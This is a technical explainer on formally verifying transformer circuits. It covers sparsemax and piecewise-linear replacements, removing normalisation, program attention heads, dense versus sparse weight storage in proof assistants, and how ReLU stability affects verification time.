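Suppose three tokens have scores 0.8, 1.2 and 0.1. In descending order, the scores are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The test is 2.2 > 1.2 for k = 1 and 2.6 > 2.0 for k = 2, which are both true. For k = 3 it is 1.3 > 2.1, which is false. The largest k that passes is 2, so τ is (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each score and replacing negative results with zero gives shares of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

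As long as the third token stays out, the first two shares are (1 + z₁ − z₂)/2 and (1 + z₂ − z₁)/2, which are linear in the scores. The conditions for staying in this case are linear inequalities too. A function like this, made of linear pieces with linear boundaries, is piecewise linear. LeakyReLU is a simpler example:

LeakyReLU(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and αx otherwise

With α = 1/10, it leaves 3 unchanged and turns −3 into −3/10.

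Piecewise-linear operations suit exact checking. They turn fractions into fractions, so a program can run them on a known input without rounding. When the input is unknown, a solver can split the problem into cases and use linear arithmetic in each, but there can be many cases. With 20 tokens, about a million sets of tokens could have nonzero shares, and every LeakyReLU doubles the number of combinations, though bounds can rule most of them out.

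Sparsemax is also easier to check in a proof assistant because only one τ makes the shares add up to 1. An untrusted program can do the sorting and supply τ, and the kernel only has to check the sum. In the example, 0.3 + 0.7 + 0 = 1, so τ = 0.5 is correct.

Sparsemax doesn't remove the products, however. Liao and colleagues encoded a small sparsemax transformer that warns when a car is about to leave its lane. It has one block, with two heads of four coordinates each, and reads 14 measurements at each of ten time steps. They simplified LayerNorm by subtracting the mean without dividing by σ. Replacing softmax with sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task. The sparsemax model was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the softmax model 98.0 per cent.

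They then searched for the smallest change to the last time step that would alter the warning. Even for this tiny network, the encoding had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 yes-or-no variables. The search averaged 2,367 seconds over five samples. Tighter bounds and a search that worked outwards from the original input reduced the average to 223 seconds. The encoding represents the network exactly, but the optimiser, Gurobi, computes in floating point, so its answers aren't formal proofs.

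### Removing normalisation

LayerNorm's mean subtraction, multiplication by γ and addition of β can all be merged into the neighbouring matrices without changing the model, but its division by σ can't, because σ depends on the input. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant, its average at the time of removal, and fine-tuned the model to compensate. Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged GPT-2 beyond repair, so they removed one at a time and trained between removals. They also penalised differences in σ between tokens, because a constant approximates σ best when σ varies little.

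This worked on all four sizes of GPT-2. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.505 on held-out web text, compared with 2.480 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms. More training didn't close the gap. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the largest model's mean loss was 130 without LayerNorm and 2.4 with it, because of a very small number of sequences. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A small rise in average loss on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the new model behaves like the old one on every input.

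*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports similar losses from a method that turns down all the internal LayerNorms together but keeps the last one. Removing that last LayerNorm is especially useful for verification, because the robustness-radius formula requires the logits to be an affine function of the final vector.

Somani applied the method of Baroni and colleagues to a model the size of GPT-2 small that he had trained with sparsemax and LeakyReLU. He replaced all 25 LayerNorms over the first 3,400 of 5,000 training steps, and the loss rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. The same training recipe with ordinary softmax, GELU and LayerNorm had reached 3.1340, so the three replacements together raised the loss by about 0.07. Nearly all of that increase came from sparsemax, and LeakyReLU added almost nothing.

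Somani had first tried a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm, called BandNorm, which splits the centred vector into positive and negative parts and limits the total size of each. Training with BandNorm raised the loss by 0.184. In a small retrained model, the verifier also returned "unknown" for robustness on half the inputs to each task, even for changes of 0.001, because it could reason only within one linear piece and those inputs were too close to a boundary between pieces. Somani found no wrong decisions among them, and a comparable model without normalisation passed at every size of change he tested.

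### Replacing an attention head with a program

After removing normalisation, Somani still had the products in attention, and at a width of 768 they made direct encoding impractical. He therefore replaced selected heads with program heads. A program head keeps the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, but a short program sets the attention shares, using only the tokens and their positions. A suitable rule for closing quotes might be "attend to the latest token that opens a quotation". The head's output is

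Σⱼ aⱼ · W_O W_V hⱼ

where hⱼ is the vector of token j. For a particular prompt, the shares aⱼ are constants, so the output is linear in the vectors.

Somani searched a restricted language of rules for the programs and accepted one only if it preserved the quote decision on all 1,280 prompts for the relevant part of the circuit. After he replaced two heads, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9, the full model got 23 of the prompts wrong.

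The obvious repair was to fine-tune the whole model, but two attempts of 10,000 steps each failed to reach exact agreement. A later run did reach it. However, deleting both program heads from the resulting model changed none of its quote decisions, even though the programs were correct. The rest of the model had another way to close quotes, which worked on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts before fine-tuning and on all of them afterwards.

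Somani then used a method he calls causally constrained calibration. He froze every parameter outside the program heads, compared hashes from before and after to confirm that none had changed, and trained only numbers inside those heads. When the heads' outputs are set to zero, the trained numbers have no effect, so the training can't have created a new way around the heads. Adjusting one multiplier per head was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right, but Somani chose a version that retrains W_V and W_O because it predicted general text slightly better.

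This step still raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 24.67 to 25.57. The loss increased by about 0.036, four times the increase from removing normalisation.

When Somani selected a circuit from the calibrated model, the head in layer 9 turned out to be unnecessary. That left the three-edge chain from the embedding through the first MLP and the program head in layer 7 to the logits.

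Somani verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in 66.61 seconds. For edge necessity, deleting any edge changed the decision on exactly 640 prompts. The circuit is a chain, so cutting it anywhere stops information about the opening quote from reaching the logits. The circuit then gives the same answer every time, which is wrong for half of a balanced list. For robustness, he set a limit of 0.01 per coordinate, and every prompt passed, with a median radius of 0.023.

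### How folding removes the search

Somani's older encoding gave the solver a variable for every intermediate value and a constraint for every operation. For the toy circuit with s = 1, a search for a wrong answer would look like this:

s = 1, h = (3/4)s, r = max(h, 0), y = r, y ≤ 0

This gives the solver four variables, but s is already known, so a program can use constant folding to work out that the other three are all 3/4. The only thing left to check is 3/4 ≤ 0, which is false.

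In the GPT-2-sized circuit, a known prompt determines the attention shares and the embedding vectors. The verifier computes the input to each LeakyReLU as an exact fraction, and the sign of that input determines which linear piece applies. Everything after that is linear, so the verifier gets an exact logit for each quotation mark and compares the two. For robustness, the changes to the final vector are unknown, but the radius formula gives the worst case directly.

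The older encoding took about 494 seconds to build a single input, so building all 1,280 would take more than a week before the solver even started. The folded version spends about 16 seconds simplifying the circuit once and then about 0.04 seconds on each prompt. Somani did not time the solver's search. He checked the folding code against the older encoding on eight prompts, and the results matched exactly.

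The amount of arithmetic is still large, because the circuit's three edges contain dense matrices. Suppose the program gives all its attention to one token, whose embedding vector, including its position, is e. The matrices after the LeakyReLU then collapse into one number gᵢ for each of the MLP's 3,072 neurons, and the difference between the two logits is

c + Σᵢ gᵢ · LeakyReLU(wᵢ · e + bᵢ)

where c is a constant, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the neuron's input weights and bias. Each wᵢ has 768 entries, so one evaluation takes about 2.4 million multiplications.

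Separate experiments on a model with about 8,000 parameters measured how much the replacements shorten a solver encoding that hasn't been folded. An assertion is one constraint given to the solver.

| Quote circuit in the small model | Assertions per edge | All four properties verified |
|---|---|---|
| BandNorm, five edges | about 113,000 | No, robustness unknown |
| No normalisation, the same five edges | about 66,000 | Yes |
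| Program heads, circuit selected again | about 31,000 | Yes |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they use the same five edges. Removing BandNorm reduced the encoding by about 40 per cent. The program-head circuit has different edges, and some edges need more constraints than others, so the program heads may not account for all of the further drop to 31,000.

### What the GPT-2-sized result leaves open

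The verified circuit is part of a heavily modified model. The model's activation function and normalisation differ from GPT-2's, and the program in layer 7 replaced what the head had learned. Somani doesn't claim that the original head followed the same rule, or that the model contained a three-edge circuit before he changed it.

Somani also used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, calibrate the heads, select the circuit and verify it, so the result gives no evidence about other prompts. A solver found a counterexample outside the list, a synthetic input of at most three tokens. Only the quote task has a verified circuit at this size, since he hasn't yet built one for brackets.

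The redundant route limits what the theorem implies about the full model. Every edge is necessary inside the circuit, but with both program heads switched off, the full model still closes 1,256 of the 1,280 quotes (98 per cent) correctly, exactly as it did before calibration. Switching off the whole circuit Somani had first selected, including its MLP, left only 710 correct decisions, not far above the 640 that a constant answer would get. The two routes therefore probably share some earlier parts.

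No proof assistant's kernel checked the proof. Somani's own code did the exact arithmetic and produced simple formulas for a solver. A bug in the exporter or the folding code could therefore produce a false result, although the eight-prompt comparison and the close match with PyTorch make a large error unlikely.

### What a Lean version would need

The Lean definitions would be fairly short because the verified circuit no longer contains sparsemax. They would cover only the program, the LeakyReLU and matrix multiplication, all over the rational numbers. Somani suggests that the method might work on ordinary models trained with softmax, since the verifier never encodes the frozen part, but he hasn't tested this. George and colleagues define attention in TorchLean with softmax, so a developer using that library would have to add program heads.

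The weights are a bigger problem. The two MLP matrices and the head's W_V and W_O contain about 4.8 million numbers, nearly all nonzero. An exporter could merge the later matrices into the 3,072 numbers gᵢ, which would roughly halve the total. But then the Lean theorem would be about the merged circuit, and someone would have to either prove the merge correct or add the exporter's multiplication to the trusted base.

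Lean would also need a proof of the formula for the robustness radius, but one short proof would cover every prompt. The kernel would then have to repeat the arithmetic for each prompt or check a proof that does so indirectly.

A Lean version could also prove more than Somani did. If the program always attends to just one token, the circuit's decision depends only on that token and its position. With two possible opening tokens and 1,024 positions, 2,048 evaluations would cover every prompt in which the program finds the right opening quote, regardless of the rest of the text. Lean could prove separately that the program finds it in every prompt of a certain form. If the circuit turned out to be wrong at some positions, a clear rule could exclude them.

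Folding works only when the prompt is known. For a continuous range of inputs, a solver still has to search, and Lean would need a certificate of the result. For linear constraints, a certificate can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For example, multiplying x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 1. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use this principle, the Farkas lemma, to check proofs from the network verifier Marabou in the theorem prover Imandra. A Lean version of their checker could handle circuits made of linear and piecewise-linear operations, but not the products in ordinary attention.

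## Dense and sparse storage inside the proof assistant

A Lean version of Somani's result would have to repeat the circuit's arithmetic for each prompt, using a kernel designed to check proofs rather than multiply matrices quickly. The amount of computation depends partly on how the definitions store the weights.

### What one matrix product costs

A processor multiplies two numbers with a single instruction, while a proof assistant starts from a definition, such as Σⱼ W1 i j * x j, and rewrites it until only a number is left. For the toy circuit's first neuron, Lean unfolds the sum into four products and then looks up each weight. The notation `![3/4, 0, 0, 0]` is shorthand for a nested function that returns 3/4 for the first index and passes any other index on to the rest of the row, so reaching the last entry takes four steps.

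Arithmetic with exact rationals requires reducing fractions. Adding 3/4 and 1/2 over a denominator of 8 gives 10/8, which Lean has to reduce to 5/4. Integers with a shared scale avoid this step. The intermediate expressions also take up memory, because the kernel builds each one as a tree of terms. The first neuron's sum, for example, passes through forms such as 3/4·1 + (0·0 + (0·0 + 0·0)) before it becomes 3/4.

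A stored zero still takes work to process. In plain evaluation, Lean looks up the zero and the input and multiplies them. A tactic can replace 0 · x with 0 without evaluating x, but every replacement adds a proof step that the kernel has to check. The only way to avoid both the multiplications and the extra proof steps is to use a definition that omits the zeros.

### Four ways to write a matrix

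TorchLean's main tensor type represents a matrix as a function from indices to numbers. The toy circuit's first matrix could be a function that returns 3/4 at row 1, column 1, 1/2 at row 2, column 2, and 0 everywhere else. This definition is short because it names only the nonzero entries, but a product that sums over all columns still calls the function 16 times and does 16 multiplications.

*Neural Networks in Imandra* (2022) shows that the way matrices are stored can matter to a theorem prover. Imandra is an industrial prover in which users write programs and prove properties of them. With matrices stored as lists of lists, the researchers could not verify ACAS Xu, a standard set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They then stored each matrix as a function that returns zero by default, and verified properties of some of the networks after pruning them. Looking up an entry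 in a list requires recursion, which Imandra has to expand step by step, while the function gives the entry directly. But the pruning may have helped as much as the new representation. *CheckINN* (2022) describes the same design and notes that these functions are defined even outside the matrix's stated dimensions, so the code needs no error handling for sizes. But multiplying matrices of the wrong sizes then raises no error, whereas TorchLean's types would reject it.

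With lists, a program can multiply a row by a vector by stepping through both together, without needing an index. But fetching an entry from the middle is slow, and every proof has to cover the case where the two lists have different lengths.

An array stores all the entries in one block. The version in TorchLean's *NN.Spec.Core.TensorArray* stores a matrix row by row, along with a proof that the number of entries equals the product of the dimensions. With indices starting at zero, entry (i, j) of a matrix with n columns is at index i·n + j, so the toy's 1/2 is at index 1·4 + 1 = 5. A theorem guarantees that this index is never past the end of the array. TorchLean's *NN.Spec.Core.TensorBridge* converts between arrays and functions in the same row-by-row order.

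The last form lists only the nonzero entries with their positions. The toy's first row becomes the single pair (column 1, 3/4), and its third row becomes an empty list.

| Form | Reading one entry | Matrix–vector product | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Runs the function | mn multiplications | Recomputes the value at every reading |
| Lists of lists | Walks to the entry | mn multiplications | Lengths may not match |
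| Array | Calculates the place, then reads it | mn multiplications | Needs a proof about its size |
| Position–value pairs | Searches the pairs | One multiplication per pair | Has to fetch the matching input for each pair |

Here m is the number of rows and n is the number of columns. Array reads are fast only in compiled programs, because in Lean's logic an array is a wrapper around a list.

### Recomputation and materialisation

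Each update to a functional tensor wraps a new function around the old one. Changing entry k of a vector f to v gives

fun i => if i = k then v else f i

After 1,000 such updates, reading an unchanged entry takes 1,000 comparisons before the lookup reaches the original function. TorchLean's *NN.Spec.Core.Tensor.Core* warns about these chains of updates in training, where every step updates the weights.

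A verified circuit's weights don't change, but its activations can cause a similar problem. If each layer's output is a function, its values aren't stored, and the next layer recalculates them each time it reads them. Take three layers, each with a 4 × 4 matrix. The last layer does 16 multiplications and reads its inputs 16 times. Each read recalculates an entry of the second layer, which takes 4 multiplications and 4 more reads. The total is 16 + 64 + 256 = 336 multiplications, compared with 48 if each layer's results were stored. With ten layers, it would be about 5.6 million instead of 160. Some evaluators cache earlier results and avoid some of this recalculation, but relying on that is risky.

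TorchLean's materialize function rebuilds a tensor as an array, evaluating each entry once. Calling it after each layer brings the count in a compiled run back to 48. TorchLean's theorem materialize_eq states that the new tensor has the same values as the old one. Lean's simplifier can use this theorem to remove the call from a statement, so a proof can ignore materialisation.

Weight sparsity limits the repetition too. If every row in those ten layers had only one nonzero weight and the product skipped the zeros, each output would depend on one entry of the previous layer. The whole calculation would take 40 multiplications even without storing anything.

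### Counting the operations

An m × n dense product takes mn multiplications. A sparse product takes k, where k is the number of nonzero entries, plus the work of handling k positions. Let c be the cost of one multiplication and the addition that follows it, including lookups and the normalising of numbers, and let p be the extra cost of handling one position. The totals are roughly

dense: mn · c

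sparse: k · (c + p)

so the sparse form is cheaper when

k / mn < c / (c + p)

If handling an entry's position takes as long as a multiplication, the sparse form is faster when fewer than half the entries are nonzero. If it takes nine times as long, fewer than one in ten must be nonzero. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so handling a position could take up to 999 times as long as a multiplication before the sparse form lost its advantage. In Somani's GPT-2-sized circuit, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so even a little time spent handling positions makes the sparse form slower.

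Real sparse formats keep the position work small. In Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs*, the first worked example is compressed sparse row (CSR), a widely used format. Take their matrix:

```
2  0  0  8  0
0  0  1  0  0
0  3  0  0  0
0  0  0  7  5
```

CSR turns it into three lists, counting columns from zero:

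```
values:     2 8 1 3 7 5
columns:    0 3 2 1 3 4
row starts: 0 2 3 4 6
```

The last two row starts are 4 and 6, so the fourth row's values are at places 4 and 5. These are 7 and 5, in columns 3 and 4, so the row's product with a vector v is 7v₃ + 5v₄. Multiplying the whole matrix by v takes six multiplications instead of 20. The lists contain 17 numbers, compared with 20 for dense storage and 18 for storing a row, a column and a value for each nonzero entry. In general, CSR needs 2k + m + 1 numbers for a matrix with m rows and k nonzero entries.

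Sparse storage can still lose most of its advantage if looking up an input by its position is slow. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 1,000 nonzero entries and the input vector is an ordinary list. For each nonzero entry, the evaluator walks about 500 steps on average to reach the matching input, or 500,000 steps in total. A dense evaluator walks along the row and the vector together, taking one step for each of its million multiplications. If a step takes as long as a multiplication, the sparse form is only about four times faster, even though it does a thousandth of the multiplications. Storing the vector in a balanced search tree reduces each lookup to about ten steps and makes the sparse form about 180 times faster than the dense one.

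Storing the matrix as pairs but keeping the dense loop would be much worse. The evaluator would look up all million entries, and if the pairs were in one unsorted list, each lookup could take up to 1,000 comparisons. It could therefore make up to a billion comparisons to avoid a million multiplications. A sparse product has to loop over the pairs instead and fetch an input for each one.

### The toy circuit, counted

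The toy circuit has a 4 × 4 matrix and an output row of four weights. In dense form, each input takes 16 + 4 = 20 multiplications, so checking all 8 inputs takes 160. Two entries of the matrix and two of the output row are nonzero, so the sparse form takes 4 multiplications per input and 32 in all.

A further saving comes from the circuit's invariance to a and b, which meet only zero weights, in the third and fourth columns of the matrix. In Lean-like notation, the statement to prove is:

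```lean
theorem out_ignores_a_b (s d a b : ℚ) :
    out ![s, d, a, b] = out ![s, d, 0, 0]
```

The proof keeps a and b unknown, so it covers all their values at once. That leaves only two cases to calculate, one for a single quote and one for a double quote.

| | Multiplications per input | Inputs to calculate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Sparse | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Dense, with the proof about a and b | 20 | 2 | 40 |
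| Sparse, with the proof about a and b | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Sparse storage reduces the work fivefold, and the proof reduces it fourfold. The proof works with either form because the third and fourth columns are zero in both. The sparse form only makes this easier to confirm, since Lean has to check that neither of the matrix's two pairs is in those columns rather than check eight zeros.

Without the proof, calculating the two cases would establish the claim for only two of the eight inputs. Suppose the first row of the matrix also had a weight of −1 in the third column. Both calculations set a and b to zero, so the circuit's output would still be correct and they would miss the error. But with s = 1 and a = 1, the first neuron would receive 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, ReLU would turn it into 0, and the circuit would output a double quote for a string that opened with a single quote.

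On larger domains, the proof matters far more than the storage. If the circuit had 20 irrelevant binary inputs instead of two, there would be about 2.1 million input combinations. The same argument would still leave two cases to calculate, while sparse storage alone would leave all 2.1 million. But the argument requires the weights on the irrelevant inputs to be exactly zero. If the weight on a were 0.001, the output would depend slightly on a, and someone would have to prove that the effect is too small to change the decision.

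### One theorem for every matrix

A claim about a network is easiest to read and reason about when it uses the ordinary sum over all columns, but the sparse form is faster to calculate. A theorem that the two always agree lets an author state the claim in one form and calculate in the other. For one row, it could look like this:

```lean
def sparseDot (row : List (Fin n × ℚ)) (x : Fin n → ℚ) : ℚ :=
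  (row.map fun p => p.2 * x p.1).sum

def entry (row : List (Fin n × ℚ)) (j : Fin n) : ℚ :=
  (row.map fun p => if p.1 = j then p.2 else 0).sum

theorem sparse_eq_dense (row : List (Fin n × ℚ)) (x : Fin n → ℚ) :
    sparseDot row x = ∑ j, entry row j * x j
```

Each p pairs a column, p.1, with a weight, p.2. The first definition computes the sparse product by multiplying each listed weight by its input and adding the results. The second gives the dense row that the list represents. Its entry in column j is the sum of the weights listed for that column, or zero if there are none.

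The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list, both sides are zero. Suppose the two sides agree for some list, and add a pair (k, w) to the front. The sparse product grows by w · xₖ. In the dense row, the entry in column k grows by w and no other entry changes, so the dense product also grows by w · xₖ. The two sides therefore agree for the longer list. Applying the theorem to each row proves the result for a matrix.

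The definition of `entry` has to handle columns that appear twice. If it returned only the first matching weight, the theorem would be false. For example, with an input of 1, the list (column 1, weight 1), (column 1, weight 2) has a sparse product of 3, but the dense product would be 1. Either `entry` can add repeated weights, or the theorem can require every column to appear at most once, which must then be proved for each list.

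Without the general theorem, an author would need a separate proof for every matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1,000 nonzero entries, a tactic would have to remove 999,000 zero products, and the kernel would have to check its steps. Any change to the weights would mean repeating all of this. The induction that proves the general theorem has two short cases whatever the size of the matrix, and the kernel checks it only once. Applying the theorem to a particular row then takes one step. Brucker and Stell's proof that their list and matrix versions of a network are equivalent serves the same purpose in Isabelle.

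The theorem doesn't show that a list contains the right weights. If the exporter writes only the sparse lists, they define the circuit, and testing them against the checkpoint is part of the export. If the Lean file also contains the dense matrix, proving that every entry matches takes mn comparisons, but only once. For 1,280 prompts, the dense form of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 1.28 billion multiplications. The sparse form takes 1.28 million, plus the one-time million comparisons.

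For floating-point arithmetic, the theorem would also require the inputs to be finite, because zero times infinity isn't a number, and the remaining terms to stay in their original order.

### Verified formats in Rocq

Liu and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind in Rocq. They work in ATL, a small language for programs on tensors, and their main result is

t = decompress (compress F t)

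where t is any tensor and F describes a storage format. It has two conditions. The format must fit the number of dimensions, and any part of it with a fixed size, such as a hash table, must have room for all the nonzero entries.

Each format is built from smaller ones called levels, each covering a single dimension. A dense level stores everything, and a compressed level stores only the nonzero parts and their positions. CSR is a dense level for the rows followed by a compressed level for the columns. A coordinate list flattens the matrix into one long row and compresses it. Anyone who adds a new level must prove a fixed set of properties about it. For example, a stored value must equal the original entry, and any entry that isn't stored must be zero. No two valid storage positions can represent the same entry, which rules out the repeated columns above. Once a level has these properties,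 the main theorem covers every format that uses it, with no new proof.

The framework can also store a matrix by its diagonals. Both nonzero entries in the toy's 4 × 4 matrix are on the main diagonal, so this format would keep the four values 3/4, 1/2, 0 and 0 and drop the other six diagonals. The first layer would then take four multiplications instead of two, but the format wouldn't need a column number for each value.

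To optimise a program, the user starts with the ordinary dense loop and replaces the matrix m with decompress (compress F m), which the theorem allows. Unfolding decompress and simplifying then produces a loop that visits only the stored entries. For CSR, the inner sum for row i becomes

Σₚ values[p] · v[columns[p]]

where p runs from the start of row i up to the start of the next row. Rocq checks that the new program computes the same result as the old one. So far the method produces only dense outputs, which suits a weight-sparse layer because its output is an ordinary vector. The step that translates loops over two sparse inputs at once into C is still unverified, but multiplying sparse weights by an ordinary vector doesn't use it.

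For most formats, the resulting C programs ran about as fast in Liu and colleagues' matrix–vector tests as programs from TACO, an established compiler for sparse tensors that comes with no such proofs. The coordinate-list programs ran at 0.78 times the speed of TACO's programs, and those that stored the matrix in small blocks ran at 1.6 times the speed. Between 3 in a million and 4 in a thousand matrix entries were nonzero, a range that includes the density of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The tests timed compiled C, so they don't show how long Rocq would take to check a theorem about a circuit.

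Other researchers have verified individual sparse programs. *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion* (2025) proves in Rocq that a C program correctly converts a coordinate list to CSR. The program sorts the entries, then counts each position once, even if the list repeats it. Together with an earlier proof about multiplying a CSR matrix by a vector, this proof covers the computation from a coordinate list to the mathematically correct product.

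*Mechanised Hypersafety Proofs about Structured Data* (2024) compares its method with an earlier proof by Kellison and colleagues about a CSR matrix–vector product in 64-bit floating point. The earlier proof used 210 lines for facts about CSR and another 204 to connect them to the program. The newer method needed 36 lines because it compares the program directly with a function that reads entries from the format, without first needing a separate mathematical model of CSR.

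### Lists against sparse vectors in Imandra

No one seems to have published timings of the same trained circuit in both dense and sparse form in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The comparison above therefore rests on operation counts, not measured times. A direct test would time the kernel on the same theorem in both forms and include the time spent proving that the forms match.

The closest measurement is in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023), which describes a checker in Imandra for Marabou's certificates. At each leaf of a certificate, the checker multiplies a vector by a matrix of constraints and confirms that the result is a contradiction. Most entries in such a matrix are zero. The paper's small example has a 4 × 9 matrix with nine nonzero entries.

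The checker has two versions, one that stores vectors as ordinary lists and one that uses search trees to store only the nonzero entries. It also has two modes. The complete mode checks the certificate's lemmas, which are bounds that Marabou derived during verification, and the partial mode accepts them without checking. The table gives times in seconds for five ACAS Xu tasks.

| Task | Lists, partial | Sparse, partial | Lists, complete | Sparse, complete |
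|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (2,9), property 3 | 167 | 15 | 878 | 4,785 |
| Network (2,9), property 4 | 207 | 11 | 1,020 | 8,818 |
| Network (3,7), property 3 | 300 | 25 | 1,494 | 1,639 |
| Network (5,7), property 3 | 58 | 50 | 311 | 12,276 |
| Network (5,9), property 3 | 425 | 31 | 2,210 | 6,265 |

On all five tasks, sparse vectors were faster in partial mode, by a factor of 1.2 to 18, and slower in complete mode, by a factor of 1.1 to 39. In the paper's closing paragraph, Desmartin and colleagues write the opposite, that sparse vectors are faster when the program checks the lemmas and slower when it doesn't. This is probably a slip, because earlier in the same appendix they name sparse vectors without lemma checking as their fastest setting and lists as the fastest for complete checking, which agrees with the table.

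Complete mode matters more for a proof because partial mode accepts the lemmas without checking them, and they make up most of the certificate. Lists were also easier to verify because Imandra already had proved facts about them, so the researchers concentrated their proofs on the list version. They regarded the slow setting as a sign of inefficient code but had not yet found the cause. One possible cause is that checking a lemma combines many rows of the matrix into one with fewer zeros, and each new entry forces the program to rebuild part of a tree.

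These times come from a compiled program that processes certificates, so they can't be used to predict how long a kernel would take to evaluate a circuit. They still show that handling the positions of nonzero entries can take more time than skipping zeros saves, even when most of the matrix is zero. A circuit's weights stay fixed during a proof, so evaluating the circuit would at least not involve rebuilding its matrices.

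## How a sparser network changes verification time

Skipping zeros shortens each evaluation of a circuit. But when the inputs vary over a continuous range, a verifier usually spends most of its time working through combinations of ReLUs that could be on or off. Sparsity therefore saves much more time when it reduces the number of these combinations than when it only removes multiplications.

### Undecided ReLUs

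On a known prompt, the input to every activation function has a known sign, which is why Somani's folding needed no search. For a range of inputs, a verifier first calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value entering each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged throughout the range. If u is at most 0, it always returns zero. In both cases the ReLU is "stable", and the verifier can replace it with a linear function. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU could be on or off, and the verifier may have to check the two cases separately.

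Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce 1,048,576 cases. Settling a single ReLU can halve the number of cases, while deleting half of a network's weights only halves the multiplications in each case. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

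Verifiers rarely have to examine every case, because fixing one ReLU narrows the ranges of later ones and can settle them. They can also split the input region into smaller boxes, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains for the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used. That verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. But in the worst case, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so handling 32,768 cases at once offsets only 15 undecided ReLUs.

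The number of undecided ReLUs also depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x + 2 and another computes 2 − x. Their sum is always 4, but adding their separate ranges gives a range of 3 to 5. Xiao and colleagues reported that in the last hidden layer of one digit classifier, simple range arithmetic left about 70 ReLUs undecided on average, while the tighter bounds of an exact verifier left about 32.

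### Two neurons, and which weight to delete

Take two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons that apply ReLU to these values:

p = x − 2y + 2

q = 3x + y

The value p lies between −1 and 5, and q lies between −4 and 4. Both ReLUs are undecided, so there are four cases.

Deleting the weight −2 from p leaves x + 2, which lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU is always on and only two cases remain. Deleting the weight on y from q instead leaves 3x, which lies between −3 and 3, so there are still four cases. Each deletion saves one multiplication, but only the first reduces the number of cases.

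Deleting both of q's incoming weights would fix the output of its ReLU, because its input would always be 0. In general, a neuron with no incoming weights outputs a constant. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) add this constant to the biases of the next layer, so they can remove the neuron without changing the network's output.

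Deleting one weight from q can still help the solver, even though its ReLU stays undecided. Before splitting into cases, a solver usually replaces each undecided ReLU with looser linear conditions. When the ReLU's input is 0, its output should be 0, but the standard conditions allow it to be as large as

−lu / (u − l)

For q, this error is 2 before the deletion and 1.5 after. A smaller error makes the solver more likely to prove the claim without splitting.

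Deleting a connection can also make verification harder. If x and y lie between 0.5 and 1, then x + y − 0.8 lies between 0.2 and 1.2, so its ReLU is always on. Deleting y leaves x − 0.8, which lies between −0.3 and 0.2. This range is half as wide, but it includes zero, so the ReLU becomes undecided.

### Separating weight sparsity from ReLU stability

Xiao and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and added one training step at a time. They used a mixed-integer solver, which gives each undecided ReLU a yes-or-no variable, to check whether shifting every pixel by up to 0.1 could change the predicted digit.

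All the networks had adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead the network. The first addition was a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes weights towards zero. Next came deleting every weight smaller than 0.001. A further step, ReLU pruning, replaced ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off with linear functions. The final addition was a stability penalty for each ReLU:

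−tanh(1 + u · l)

The product u · l is positive when both bounds have the same sign, so minimising this penalty encourages ReLUs to settle.

| Training, with each step added to the last | Undecided ReLUs (average) | Average solving time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,517.9 | 2,970 s | 19.0% |
| Penalty on weight size | 505.3 | 22.0 s | 82.2% |
| Small weights deleted | 502.7 | 11.7 s | 89.1% |
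| ReLU pruning | 278.2 | 6.4 s | 91.6% |
| Stability penalty | 101.0 | 0.49 s | 94.3% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes per image.

The row for deleted weights comes closest to isolating the effect of zero weights. The number of undecided ReLUs hardly changed, but solving time almost halved and setup time per problem fell from 79 to 19 seconds. The stability penalty cut the number of undecided ReLUs by nearly two thirds and made solving 13 times faster, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.94 to 98.68 per cent. The penalty on weight size had both effects, so weight sparsity and stability are hard to separate completely.

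The number of undecided ReLUs doesn't predict solving time by itself. On a harder task with small colour photographs, a network with 54 undecided ReLUs took 22 seconds on average, far longer than the digit network with 101. Xiao and colleagues found that some individual problems took a long time despite having few yes-or-no variables, and they left the reason as an open question.

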